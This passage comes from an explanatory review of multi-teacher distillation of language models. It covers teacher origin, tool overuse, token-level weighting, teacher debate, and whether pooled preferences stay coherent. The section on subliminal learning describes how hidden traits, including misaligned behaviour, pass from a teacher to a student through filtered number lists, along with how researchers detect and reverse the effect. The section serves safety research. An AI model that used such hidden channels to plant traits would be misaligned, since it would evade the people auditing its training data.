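Li and colleagues also combined teachers of different origins to train a student with 7 billion parameters. The cross-origin Light-R1-14B scored the student's mathematics answers, and the same-origin Polaris-7B scored its answers in science and instruction following. Polaris-7B is also strong at mathematics, solving 62.5% of the problems in the 2026 AIME, an American competition for school students.

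As the share of mathematics prompts, which went to Light-R1-14B, rose from 24% to 76%, the student's accuracy fell steadily on all four mathematics tests. Using only Light-R1-14B gave the worst result on every test. The student had been learning much of its mathematics from the science teacher, and each added mathematics prompt replaced one that Polaris-7B would have scored.

In another combination, the mathematics teacher was same-origin and the science teacher cross-origin. Even when the two teachers had equal shares of the prompts, the student's science score moved towards the mathematics teacher's level. So a same-origin teacher's influence can exceed its share of the prompts.

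Shared ancestry may matter mainly because it keeps the teacher's and student's predictions close. That would fit Ma and colleagues' failed attempt to use Qwen3-235B as a teacher, since its predictions started much further from the student's than the original specialist's did. It would also mean that a same-origin teacher could lose its advantage after enough further training. Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned same-origin teacher worked about as well as one trained by reinforcement learning, but they add that fine-tuned teachers often fail to pass on all their skill in large-scale training.

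### A student that uses tools too often

Benchmark scores for separate subjects can miss changes in a choice that cuts across them, such as whether to use a tool. In *Behavior Leverage Imbalance in Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) studied a model that can either call a tool, such as a search function, or answer directly. They trained two teachers from Qwen3.5-9B, one on examples that end in a tool call and the other on examples that end in a direct answer. A student built from the same base model learned from the teacher that matched each example. The loss was the Jensen–Shannon divergence plus a small ordinary fine-tuning term to keep the tool calls correctly formatted.

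| Model | Called a tool when one was needed | Called a tool when a direct answer was right | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.5% | 7.2% | 80.7% |
| Fine-tuned on both kinds of example | 75.5% | 4.9% | 85.3% |
| Distilled from both teachers | 91.4% | 13.7% | 88.9% |
| Distilled, with Soft Clamp | 87.5% | 9.0% | 89.2% |

The distilled student made more correct decisions than the fine-tuned model but called tools unnecessarily almost three times as often. In simulated multi-turn conversations, it repeated an identical call in 16.7% of turns, compared with 2.5% for the fine-tuned model.

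The training totals did not predict this result. Tool-call examples supplied 13% fewer tokens than direct answers, and their average divergence per token was 12% lower. Shen and colleagues suggest that a token's position matters more than the size of its loss. The marker that opens a tool call commits the model to everything that follows, so a small shift in that token's probability changes the whole response. The direct-answer teacher's corrections are spread over many words, most of which affect only a phrase.

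Their evidence for this is a correlation across four variants of the method, in which the students that gave the marker more probability on direct-answer examples also called tools unnecessarily more often. Li and colleagues' results suggest another possible cause, compatible with the first. A teacher trained only on tool calls probably favours them on all prompts, and its influence could have spread to prompts it never scored.

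The paper's remedy, Soft Clamp, limits the loss on any single token to a fixed multiple of the average but still lets that token contribute to training. It cut unnecessary calls from 13.7% to 9.0%, but necessary calls also fell by 3.9 points, so the student mostly just called tools less often overall. On a broader test that included asking the user for missing information, all the distilled students did worse than the original model, and Soft Clamp made almost no difference (65.0% with it, 64.9% without it, and 72.8% for the original). These results come from single training runs on one base model.

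### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A shared base can also transmit traits that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. As Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe it, the main experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model, in an instruction that the student never receives, that it loves owls.
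2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, and a filter removes any output that mentions the trait.
3. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining numbers. Asked for its favourite animal, it now tends to choose the owl.

Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way. The effect is most reliable when the teacher and student come from the same model.

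Blank and colleagues explain it with steering vectors. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and a steering vector is a fixed list that researchers add to them to change the model's behaviour. The instruction to love owls works much like such a vector. Adding the vector might make the model favour owls in conversation and, by an accident of this particular network, write slightly more 7s than 3s. The filter would remove the owls but leave the extra 7s. A student with the same weights could reproduce the extra 7s by shifting its activations in the same direction, which would also give it the preference for owls. In a different network, the extra 7s would correspond to a shift unrelated to owls.

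To test this, Blank and colleagues computed the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with and without the instruction. During training, the student's activations moved steadily in that direction, while those of a student trained on ordinary numbers hardly moved that way. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the effect. Adding the vector to a model with no instruction made it write numbers that passed on the trait. Reversing the student's own shift removed more than half of its new preference, so the vector explains much but not all of the effect.

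The vectors were also specific to each model. Steering Qwen with its own vector improved its predictions of Qwen's numbers, but steering OLMo with OLMo's vector made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

Researchers disagree about whether this happens in ordinary training. Blank and colleagues found the effect only when they trained a small set of add-on weights, using an optimizer such as Adam that adjusts the step size for each weight. When they trained all the weights of three different models, the preference didn't transfer. But Cloud and colleagues had found the effect in small networks after a single step of plain gradient descent. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Nief and colleagues (2026) consider the effect an artifact of training add-on weights.

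In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found that a dataset can contain a trait even when the student doesn't pick it up. They searched for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to produce a given set of numbers. In theory, this is the instruction the teacher received. In 18 of 20 attempts, their method recovered an instruction that named the right animal. It also worked on datasets that hadn't changed the student's preferences, which suggests that the way the student trains determines whether a hidden trait appears.

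A student can also carry a trait that doesn't show in its answers. Vo and colleagues trained chains of ten students, each a fresh copy of the base model that learned from numbers generated by the previous model. When asked to choose an animal, the first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the first student in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. When they removed the default instruction used in training, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their activations still leaned in the teachers' direction. Two of the three chains began with teachers chosen because most of their output passed the filter, so the rate of decay may not be typical.

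Traits can transfer between different models under some conditions. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Draganov and colleagues in which this happened when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Vo and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which ordinary text carried a trait between architectures. Number lists may be a special case, since they contain little that two different networks would represent in the same way. Practical distillation usually uses broad prompts and ordinary text, so giving the student a different base model does not reliably prevent transfer.

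### If only some members share the student's base

None of these studies trains a student on several teachers with different hidden traits. In the closest one, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave one teacher two favourite colours at once. They compared 50 pairs of colours whose steering vectors pointed in similar directions with 50 whose vectors pointed in opposing directions. The student's preference rose for one colour and fell for the other in 22% of the similar pairs and 58% of the opposing ones, so conflicting traits often failed to blend evenly. Two separate teachers might give a different result, because here one model had combined both instructions before it wrote any numbers.

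Their experiments with one trait also show that a student can develop a preference its teacher never had. A teacher told to like emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. Across 30 settings with 30 traits each, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75% of cases.

An ensemble should dilute a trait that only one member has, but not one that all its members inherited from a common base. As a rough calculation, if only one of five equally weighted members has a hidden trait that makes a certain token 10% more likely, either way of pooling makes the token about 2% more likely, so the student gets about a fifth of the signal. Nobody has measured how much dilution is enough to keep the trait out of the student.

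If only some members share the student's base model, the steering-vector account predicts that hidden traits will come mainly from those members, while the others contribute what is visible in their text. Li and colleagues' results with teachers of mixed origin suggest that ordinary skills also come mainly from same-origin teachers. If a developer adds outside models to correct a flaw common to the student's family, weighting all members equally might not be enough, because the same-origin members could still have the most influence.

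### Weighting teachers by reliability

If prompt routing can't keep the teachers apart, they can instead be weighted at each token. At each token of the student's answer, Sun and colleagues measure how far each specialist's predictions have moved from those of the checkpoint all the specialists started from. They divide this by that specialist's average movement and give more weight to specialists with higher scores. The division is necessary because some specialists change more than others in general. On mathematics prompts, for example, the code specialist had moved further on average than the mathematics specialist (6.33 against 4.08).

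The table gives average scores over five training runs on prompts that each needed one skill. In the single-specialist rows, one specialist scored every answer, whatever its subject.

| Teacher for the student | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 17.0 | 16.0 | 41.7 | 24.9 |
| Mathematics specialist only | 21.8 | 17.0 | 40.8 | 26.5 |
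| Code specialist only | 20.4 | 20.8 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| Instruction specialist only | 16.4 | 15.6 | 48.3 | 26.8 |
| All three, equal weights | 20.1 | 18.7 | 45.0 | 28.0 |
| Specialist chosen by subject label | 22.6 | 20.5 | 47.5 | 30.2 |
| All three, weighted at each token | 21.9 | 20.7 | 47.6 | 30.0 |

The student with equal weights scored slightly above the average of the three single-specialist students in every subject. In mathematics, for example, it scored 20.1 and the average was 19.5. This is unusually direct evidence that a student can inherit roughly its teachers' average ability, which is a poor result when only one of them is good at the task.

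Weighting the specialists at each token did about as well as using subject labels, and it needs no labels. It was more useful on a second set of prompts, many of which combined two skills, such as a mathematics problem whose answer must follow a set format. On these prompts it closed 98.0% of the gap between the starting student and the specialists, compared with 54.5% for the best alternative that needs no labels. But the method measures how much a specialist has changed, not whether the specialist is right, so one with a strongly trained bad habit would get more weight wherever the habit appears. The method also requires a shared starting checkpoint, so it can't weight teachers that started from different ones.

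In *Beyond the Best Teacher* (Lu, Chen and Tang, 2026), each teacher attempts every training problem 16 times, and its weight on that problem depends on how often it succeeds. A teacher that succeeds 90% of the time would get 77% of the weight against one that succeeds 60% of the time, and teachers below a minimum success rate get none. Averaging can still dilute an unusual choice by the best teacher, so the method adds a small second loss for tokens that the best teacher favours much more than the other reliable teachers do.

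The teachers also differ by design. All four start from the same checkpoint, but each new one trains only on problems that the earlier ones solve no more than half the time. The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter student beat its strongest teacher by 2.0% in mathematics, 8.3% in code and 6.9% in instruction following. These gains are relative, and the first teacher solved only about 15% of the mathematics problems, so the gain there is a few tenths of a percentage point. The method works only for tasks where a program can check the answers.

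### Choosing one teacher for each token

Wei, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility Matters*, change teachers partway through an answer. Their experiments use two teachers and several ways of choosing between them:

- by section, for example with a reasoning model scoring the student's plan and a specialist scoring the code that follows
- by confidence, which favours the teacher whose next-token probabilities have the lower entropy
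- by similarity, which favours the teacher whose predictions or internal features are closer to the student's

The program can follow the chosen teacher alone or combine both in an arithmetic pool weighted by the scores. Wei and colleagues report Pass@k gains of more than ten percentage points on some tasks over both ordinary on-policy distillation and the specialist teachers. More varied answers can raise Pass@k, so variety may account for part of the gain.

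They point out that the best rule for choosing teachers token by token can't do worse than the best single teacher, because using one teacher throughout is itself a possible rule. But this doesn't help anyone find the best rule. Confidence is a good guide only if the confident teacher is also right. For similarity, they prove in a simplified model that a student learns faster from the teacher whose features are closer to its own, which fits Li and colleagues' findings on origin. But a rule based on similarity would tend to pick a same-origin teacher over a better one of different origin, so the student would come to resemble models of its own origin even more.

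### Letting the teachers debate

The other remedies change how much each teacher's predictions count but leave the predictions themselves alone. *MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the teachers discuss the problem first. Each writes a response, reads the others' and revises its own over several rounds. Each teacher then gives its confidence from 0 to 100 and scores the student's answer after seeing the whole debate. The student never receives the debate, so it has to learn to answer as if it had.

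For programming, Wang and colleagues use reverse KL as the loss, so the student's target is a geometric pool of the teachers' predictions after the debate. For tasks with many steps, they run a new debate at each step and use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because its gradient stays bounded even when the student generates text to which the teachers assign almost no probability.

With Qwen3 teachers of 14 and 8 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion, the method beat distillation from the stronger teacher alone by 2.4% on average for tasks with tools and by 3.7% for programming. It also ranked first in all six teacher-student combinations tested.

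The confidence scores probably contribute little to this. Under their formula, a teacher with a confidence of 90 gets 57% of the weight against one with 60, and even 100 against 0 gives only 73%. Most of the benefit must come from the debate. Reading the same discussion may bring the teachers' predictions closer together, so that pooling them involves less compromise, but a mistaken teacher that argues well could also persuade a correct one. The teachers in each test came from the same family of Qwen models, so it isn't known whether debate would help as much between models from different developers.

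## Coherence: whether disagreeing models distil into one consistent agent

Most tests score a student one answer at a time, so they don't show whether its answers are consistent with each other. This matters especially when the teachers disagree, because the average of individually consistent teachers can be inconsistent.

A coherent model chooses as if from one stable set of preferences. Three tests check for this:

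- The cycle test: the model never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
- The added-option test: how strongly the model favours A over B stays the same when C is also on offer.
- The rewording test: the model gives the same answer when the wording of a question changes but its meaning doesn't.

An agent with the cycle in the first test would pay a small fee to swap A for C, another to swap C for B and a third to swap B for A. It would then have A again and have paid three fees.

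The added-option test can be too strict. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The commuter should now take the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. This changes the ratio of car to red bus from 1:1 to 2:1, but nothing is wrong with the commuter's preferences. The test works best when the new option isn't a near-copy of an old one.

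### Consistent voters, inconsistent majority

Suppose model 1 ranks three options A, B, C, model 2 ranks them B, C, A, and model 3 ranks them C, A, B. Models 1 and 3 prefer A to B, models 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and models 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, although each model's own ranking is consistent. Condorcet formalized this voting paradox in 1785.

A student trained on these votes can copy the cycle. Its forward KL target for each pair is the share of votes, two thirds to one third, and a student that matches it has a cross-entropy of 0.637 nats. A student that had to give each option one fixed score and choose by comparing scores would do best by scoring all three options equally, with a cross-entropy of 0.693 nats. The loss therefore favours the student that copies the cycle.

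### Adding a third option

A similar problem can occur with only two models. Suppose each model gives an option a probability proportional to a fixed weight. Model 1 assigns a, b and c weights of 9, 1 and 90, and model 2 assigns them weights of 1, 9 and 0.1. The table shows the probabilities when only a and b are on offer and when c is added.

| | a (of two) | b (of two) | a (of three) | b (of three) | c (of three) |
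|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Geometric pool | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Each model passes the added-option test, because model 1 favours a over b by nine to one with or without c, and model 2 favours b over a by the same margin. Their arithmetic pool fails it. The pool makes a and b equally likely when they are the only options, but b becomes nearly five times as likely as a when c is added. Model 1 then puts 90% of its probability on c, leaving only 10% for a and b, so model 2 mostly determines the pooled ratio of a to b. The geometric pool keeps a and b equally likely in both cases.

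This follows from how the models choose. A weight can be written as exp(u(k)), where u(k) is the model's utility for option k, a number that is higher for options it favours more. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the geometric pool of such models is another model of the same kind, whose utility is the weighted average of the members' utilities. The ratio between its probabilities for two options is

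g(a) / g(b) = exp( Σᵢ wᵢ ( uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b) ) )

The utility of c doesn't appear in this formula, so adding c can't change the ratio. The pool's preferences can't form a cycle either, because it has a single utility for each option. If the three voters above had utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for their first, second and third choices, every option would have an average utility of 1 and the pool would be indifferent among them.

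This guarantee holds only if the student imitates the pool exactly. In the voting example, the pool is indifferent between the options in every pair, so small errors determine which one the student slightly prefers. If the errors on the three pairs were independent, a quarter of such students would have a weak cycle.

The members must also choose from one shared set of options. A language model writes an answer token by token, and a geometric pool over tokens generally differs from one over whole answers. A constant ratio between the probabilities of two tokens therefore doesn't ensure a constant ratio between the probabilities of two answers.

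Finally, the members must themselves be coherent in this sense. Suppose each voter gives its preferred option a probability of 0.9 in every pair, however far apart the two options are in its ranking. The geometric pool then has the same cycle as the majority vote, with a probability of about 0.68 for each winner. These voters are not coherent, because a model that chose by exponentiated utility and favoured both A over B and B over C by 9:1 would favour A over C by 81:1, not 9:1.

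### When every member gains

A group could be coherent and still make choices that suit none of its members. Lee and colleagues study when a group forms a composite agent that benefits each of its members. They model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The group's distribution P is the geometric pool of the members. Member i's gain from joining is the change in its expected utility:

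gain(i) = Σₖ P(k) log Pᵢ(k) − Σₖ Pᵢ(k) log Pᵢ(k)

They call a group unanimously compositional if no member loses, and the strict version requires every member to gain.

With only two outcomes, two members that differ can't both gain. If member i gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the formula simplifies to

gain(i) = (x − xᵢ) log( xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ) )

The pool's probability always lies between the members' probabilities. If one member gives "yes" 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, the equal-weight pool gives it 0.79. The member at 0.6 gains 0.08 and the member at 0.9 loses 0.25. If the members give "yes" 0.9 and 0.1, the pool gives it 0.5 and each member loses 0.88.

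Under arithmetic pooling, the members can't all gain, however many outcomes there are. The average gain, using the pool's weights, is

− (the members' knowledge uncertainty) − (average KL from the pool to each member)

Neither quantity in parentheses can be negative, so unless the members are identical, the average gain is below zero and at least one member must lose. Lee and colleagues explain this by comparing it to a random dictatorship. If one member strongly opposes the others, the others lose heavily whenever chance puts that member in charge.

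With three or more outcomes and geometric pooling, every member can gain. Suppose one member gives three outcomes probabilities of (0.6, 0.3999, 0.0001) and another gives (0.6, 0.0001, 0.3999). They share a first choice, and each nearly rules out the other's second choice. Their geometric pool is about (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and both members gain 0.07. But if the smallest probabilities were 0.001 instead of 0.0001, with 0.399 for the second choices, both members would lose 0.04.

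Lee and colleagues also prove that, for some groups, no choice of weights benefits every member. Even when a member gains from joining, one of its own parts can lose.

The main objection is that a model's log-probability may not be its utility. Lee and colleagues justify equating the two by noting that language models are trained to maximize the log-probability of text. But that training rewards accurate prediction, and a forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance doesn't necessarily want rain.

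Oddly, the definition also means that an agent's expected utility is highest when the group always picks the outcome the agent finds most likely. An agent that splits its probability 60:40 would therefore do better by this measure if it gave up its own distribution. The gains in the three-outcome example arise this way, because the pool concentrates on the shared first choice. Reinforcement learning also changes what a model is trained to maximize. Lee and colleagues describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline and don't claim that its "personas" are identifiable parts of a real network.

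### Is a committee an agent?

Researchers in agent foundations, the theory of what makes something an agent, have debated whether a committee can be consistent without being a single agent. John Wentworth originally argued that it can. An agent might keep a mushroom pizza when offered anchovy and keep an anchovy pizza when offered mushroom. Nobody can exploit it by trading in circles, but it has no fixed ranking of the two. A committee behaves like this when every member can veto a trade. Wentworth argued that such committees are a natural way to describe any system with consistent but incomplete preferences, including a financial market.

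Wentworth later abandoned this view, and *Why Not Subagents?* argues against it. In its example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with those two. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gives up his veto, they have a complete ranking from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

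To calculate the benefit, suppose they start with cheese and get two random offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy.

| Final pizza | With vetoes | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Pepperoni | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| Anchovy | 3/9 | 3/9 |

The agreement replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged, so both of them do better. With other numbers, the chance of anchovy would change unless they randomized which vetoes to give up. The general claim is that a group with incomplete preferences has an incentive to keep making agreements until it acts as a single utility maximizer.

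The post presents this as an intuitive argument and lists several weaknesses. The members may expect different offers, so that no agreement appeals to both, or bargaining may break down. The argument is also inconsistent in assuming that they plan ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they trade.

A geometric target gives the student a complete set of preferences by averaging the teachers' utilities, but the engineers set the weights because the teachers don't bargain during distillation. A student that has learned the whole-answer average is closer to the original committee, since its preferences depend on what it has already written. The post suggests that a designer or a training process could complete a system's preferences as bargaining would, but this requires some pressure towards good outcomes, and a distillation loss rewards only similarity to the teachers.

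### Garrabrant's case for geometric averaging

Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, argues for multiplying values instead of adding them in a wide range of decisions. The geometric average of several values raises each one to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. *The Geometric Expectation*, one of the posts in that series, points out that three well-known methods all maximize such an average:

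- Nash bargaining chooses the outcome with the highest product of the parties' utilities.
- Kelly betting chooses the bet with the highest geometric average of the gambler's final wealth.
- The logarithmic score rewards a forecaster for the geometric average of the probabilities given to what actually happens.

For groups, the appeal of the geometric average is fairness. Suppose option a gives one member a utility of 1 and the other 0.2, and option b does the reverse. The arithmetic average is 0.6 whether the group chooses a, chooses b or tosses a coin. The geometric average is about 0.45 for either option alone but 0.6 for the coin toss, because the toss gives each member an expected utility of 0.6. The geometric rule therefore favours the coin toss, which gives both members a chance of getting their preferred option.

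That preference breaks a standard axiom of rational choice, under which a mixture of two options is never better than both of them. Garrabrant accepts this and rejects the axiom. Geometric averages also depend on where zero is, as commenters on the post noted. An equal chance of $0.01 or $100 looks like a poor bet because its geometric average is $1. For someone with $1,000, the same bet looks good because the geometric average of their final wealth is about $1,049. Utilities often have no natural zero and can be negative.

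This argument doesn't directly support using the geometric pool for distillation. The geometric pool multiplies probabilities, which amounts to taking the arithmetic average of utilities if models choose by exponentiated utility, whereas Nash bargaining multiplies the utilities themselves. A student trained on the geometric pool would be indifferent between a and b in the example above and would have no special preference for a fair mixture.

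### Several orderings inside one model

Even a single language model may contain several sets of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair of items in lists of 50. The models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more inhabitants or the isotope with the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a large survey on self-driving cars. The researchers used four wordings, presented the options in both orders and labelled them randomly.

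The researchers first tested whether noise could explain the cycles they found. If a model had one score per item and some random error, then whenever it usually picked A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it made the more frequent of those two choices. The models broke this rule far more than any such noisy score could explain, in nearly all combinations of model and task. They still broke it significantly when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

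Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five internal orderings, picked at random with fixed weights. The table shows the effective number of orderings. Two orderings with equal weight count as 2, and two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
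| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The model with several orderings usually predicted hidden comparisons at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. It had little or no advantage on jokes and city populations, even though some of the ordering counts there are high, so the exact counts deserve some caution. Four of the 28 fits also converged poorly, and the method became unreliable at five orderings in tests on artificial data. Chawla and colleagues add that correlated errors between items could look like several orderings.

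The table also allows a rough before-and-after comparison, which Chawla and colleagues don't make. It includes DeepSeek-R1 14B, one of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, and Qwen 2.5 14B, a model from its base family. The distilled model has many more orderings on moral dilemmas (4.9 against 2.8) and about as many or slightly fewer on the other tasks. This is weak evidence that distillation can add inconsistency. There was only one teacher, the count of 4.9 is near the method's limit, and the version of Qwen tested may differ from the one DeepSeek started with.

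### Training a model towards its own majority answer

Hejabi and colleagues did measure consistency before and after training, though with one model's answers to different wordings in place of several models. They used 11 sets of classification questions with 4 to 15 wordings each and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways, without using the correct answers:

- Swarm distillation, an earlier method, pulls the probabilities for every wording towards their plain average, which is an arithmetic pool.
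- Majority training takes the answer that more than half of the wordings produce, treats it as a hard label and trains every wording on it. It skips questions with no majority.
- Their full method, Flip-Flop Consistency, adds a second loss to majority training. This loss pulls the remaining wordings towards the average of those that most confidently gave the majority answer.

Agreement in the table is the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question produce the same answer. F1 again measures accuracy.

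| Training | Agreement between wordings | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 47.5 |
| Plain average of all wordings | 66.5% | 48.9 |
| Majority answer | 78.5% | 55.9 |
| Majority answer and confident wordings | 78.5% | 56.5 |

Training towards the plain average did not make the model more consistent, although a student that matched this average exactly would give the same answer to every wording. Hejabi and colleagues suggest that the average includes too many poor predictions. Nearly all of the improvement came from majority training, and it carried over to wordings and datasets the model hadn't trained on, with agreement rising in 64 of 80 pairs of training and test datasets.

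Models that became more consistent didn't always become more accurate. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, a Llama model's agreement rose from 59% to 65% while its F1 fell from 35 to 30. The majority answer is unreliable on questions that a model usually gets wrong, and training on it makes the errors more uniform.

These results cover only the rewording test, for small models and questions with fixed answers. They don't show whether a student of several separate models would pass the cycle or added-option tests. To find out, researchers would need to ask the members and the student the same pairwise questions, then reword the questions and add options. Reflection's check for "split-braining" in Beam comes closest to a rewording test of such a student, but Reflection published no figures for it.

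### Does coherence cost minority views?

Majority training removes whatever the minority of wordings favoured. When ensemble members represent people's opinions, it removes minority views. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in reward functions, which score a model's responses so that training can favour the better ones. Developers usually fit one reward function to many people's judgments.

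Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. A single reward function must score one of them higher, and if it favors A, the preferences of the other 30% have no influence. Halpern and colleagues instead use a small ensemble of reward functions and require the share of functions that prefer A to match the share of people who do. They call this pairwise calibration and measure its error as the squared gap between the two shares, averaged over pairs of responses. For this pair, a single function has an error of at least 0.3², or 0.09, while an ensemble of ten functions, seven of which prefer A, has no error.

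They prove that a small ensemble is enough. If they draw k people at random and use those people's preferences as the reward functions, the expected squared gap for any pair is at most 1/(4k). So 25 functions can bring the average error down to 0.01, however large the population is. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even in simple cases, so they build an approximate one step by step. In their experiments, these ensembles matched people's divided opinions better than the best possible single deterministic reward function.

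The ensemble would also reproduce the voting cycle. Three reward functions with the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB give exactly the two-to-one votes, and each one is consistent. The inconsistency appears only when one model has to represent all three orderings.

But pairwise votes don't show which views the same people hold. If opinion is evenly split on every pair of three options, half of the people might hold the order ABC and half CBA, or half might hold BAC and half CAB. Halpern and colleagues therefore don't try to recover the real groups. The same ambiguity is a reason to be cautious about the orderings that Chawla and colleagues inferred.

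Their results for the moral dilemmas show that one consistent ordering can leave out less common human views. The fit to human answers had three components. The largest, at 59%, tended to protect children and pregnant women. Another, at 26%, tended to protect law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. The remaining 15% matched neither clearly. Gemma 4 31B, the most consistent model on these questions, had a single ordering close to the 59% component, so its answers reflected only the most common human view.

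A student that samples answers in proportion to how many ensemble members give them would keep the minority's answers but not its whole viewpoint, much as a student trained on averaged token probabilities can write "yes no". Suppose 70% of members always protect the vulnerable and 30% always protect people of high status. A student that draws each answer independently in these proportions would mix the two views on 42% of pairs of related questions. To avoid this, the student would have to pick one view and keep it for a whole conversation, but it would then give different users different answers to the same question.

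The veto in geometric pooling helps only a minority that is nearly certain. Suppose four of five members give "yes" a probability of 0.9. If the fifth gives it 0.1, the arithmetic pool is 0.74 and the geometric pool is 0.79, so geometric pooling gives this dissenter less influence. If the fifth gives it 0.0001, the arithmetic pool is 0.72 and the geometric pool is 0.48.

Halpern and colleagues keep the ensemble after training and produce one language model for each reward function. A service could show users several answers, let them choose the model whose outlook suits them, or pick a model at random for each request. This preserves the minority's views but requires storing and running several models.

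A minority ordering can reflect a factual error rather than someone's values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its dominant ordering. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, so both positions are wrong. Training the model on its dominant ordering would make it consistent but still wrong, while a compromise would be closer to the truth. On moral questions, there may be no true position in between, and a compromise might be unacceptable to everyone consulted.
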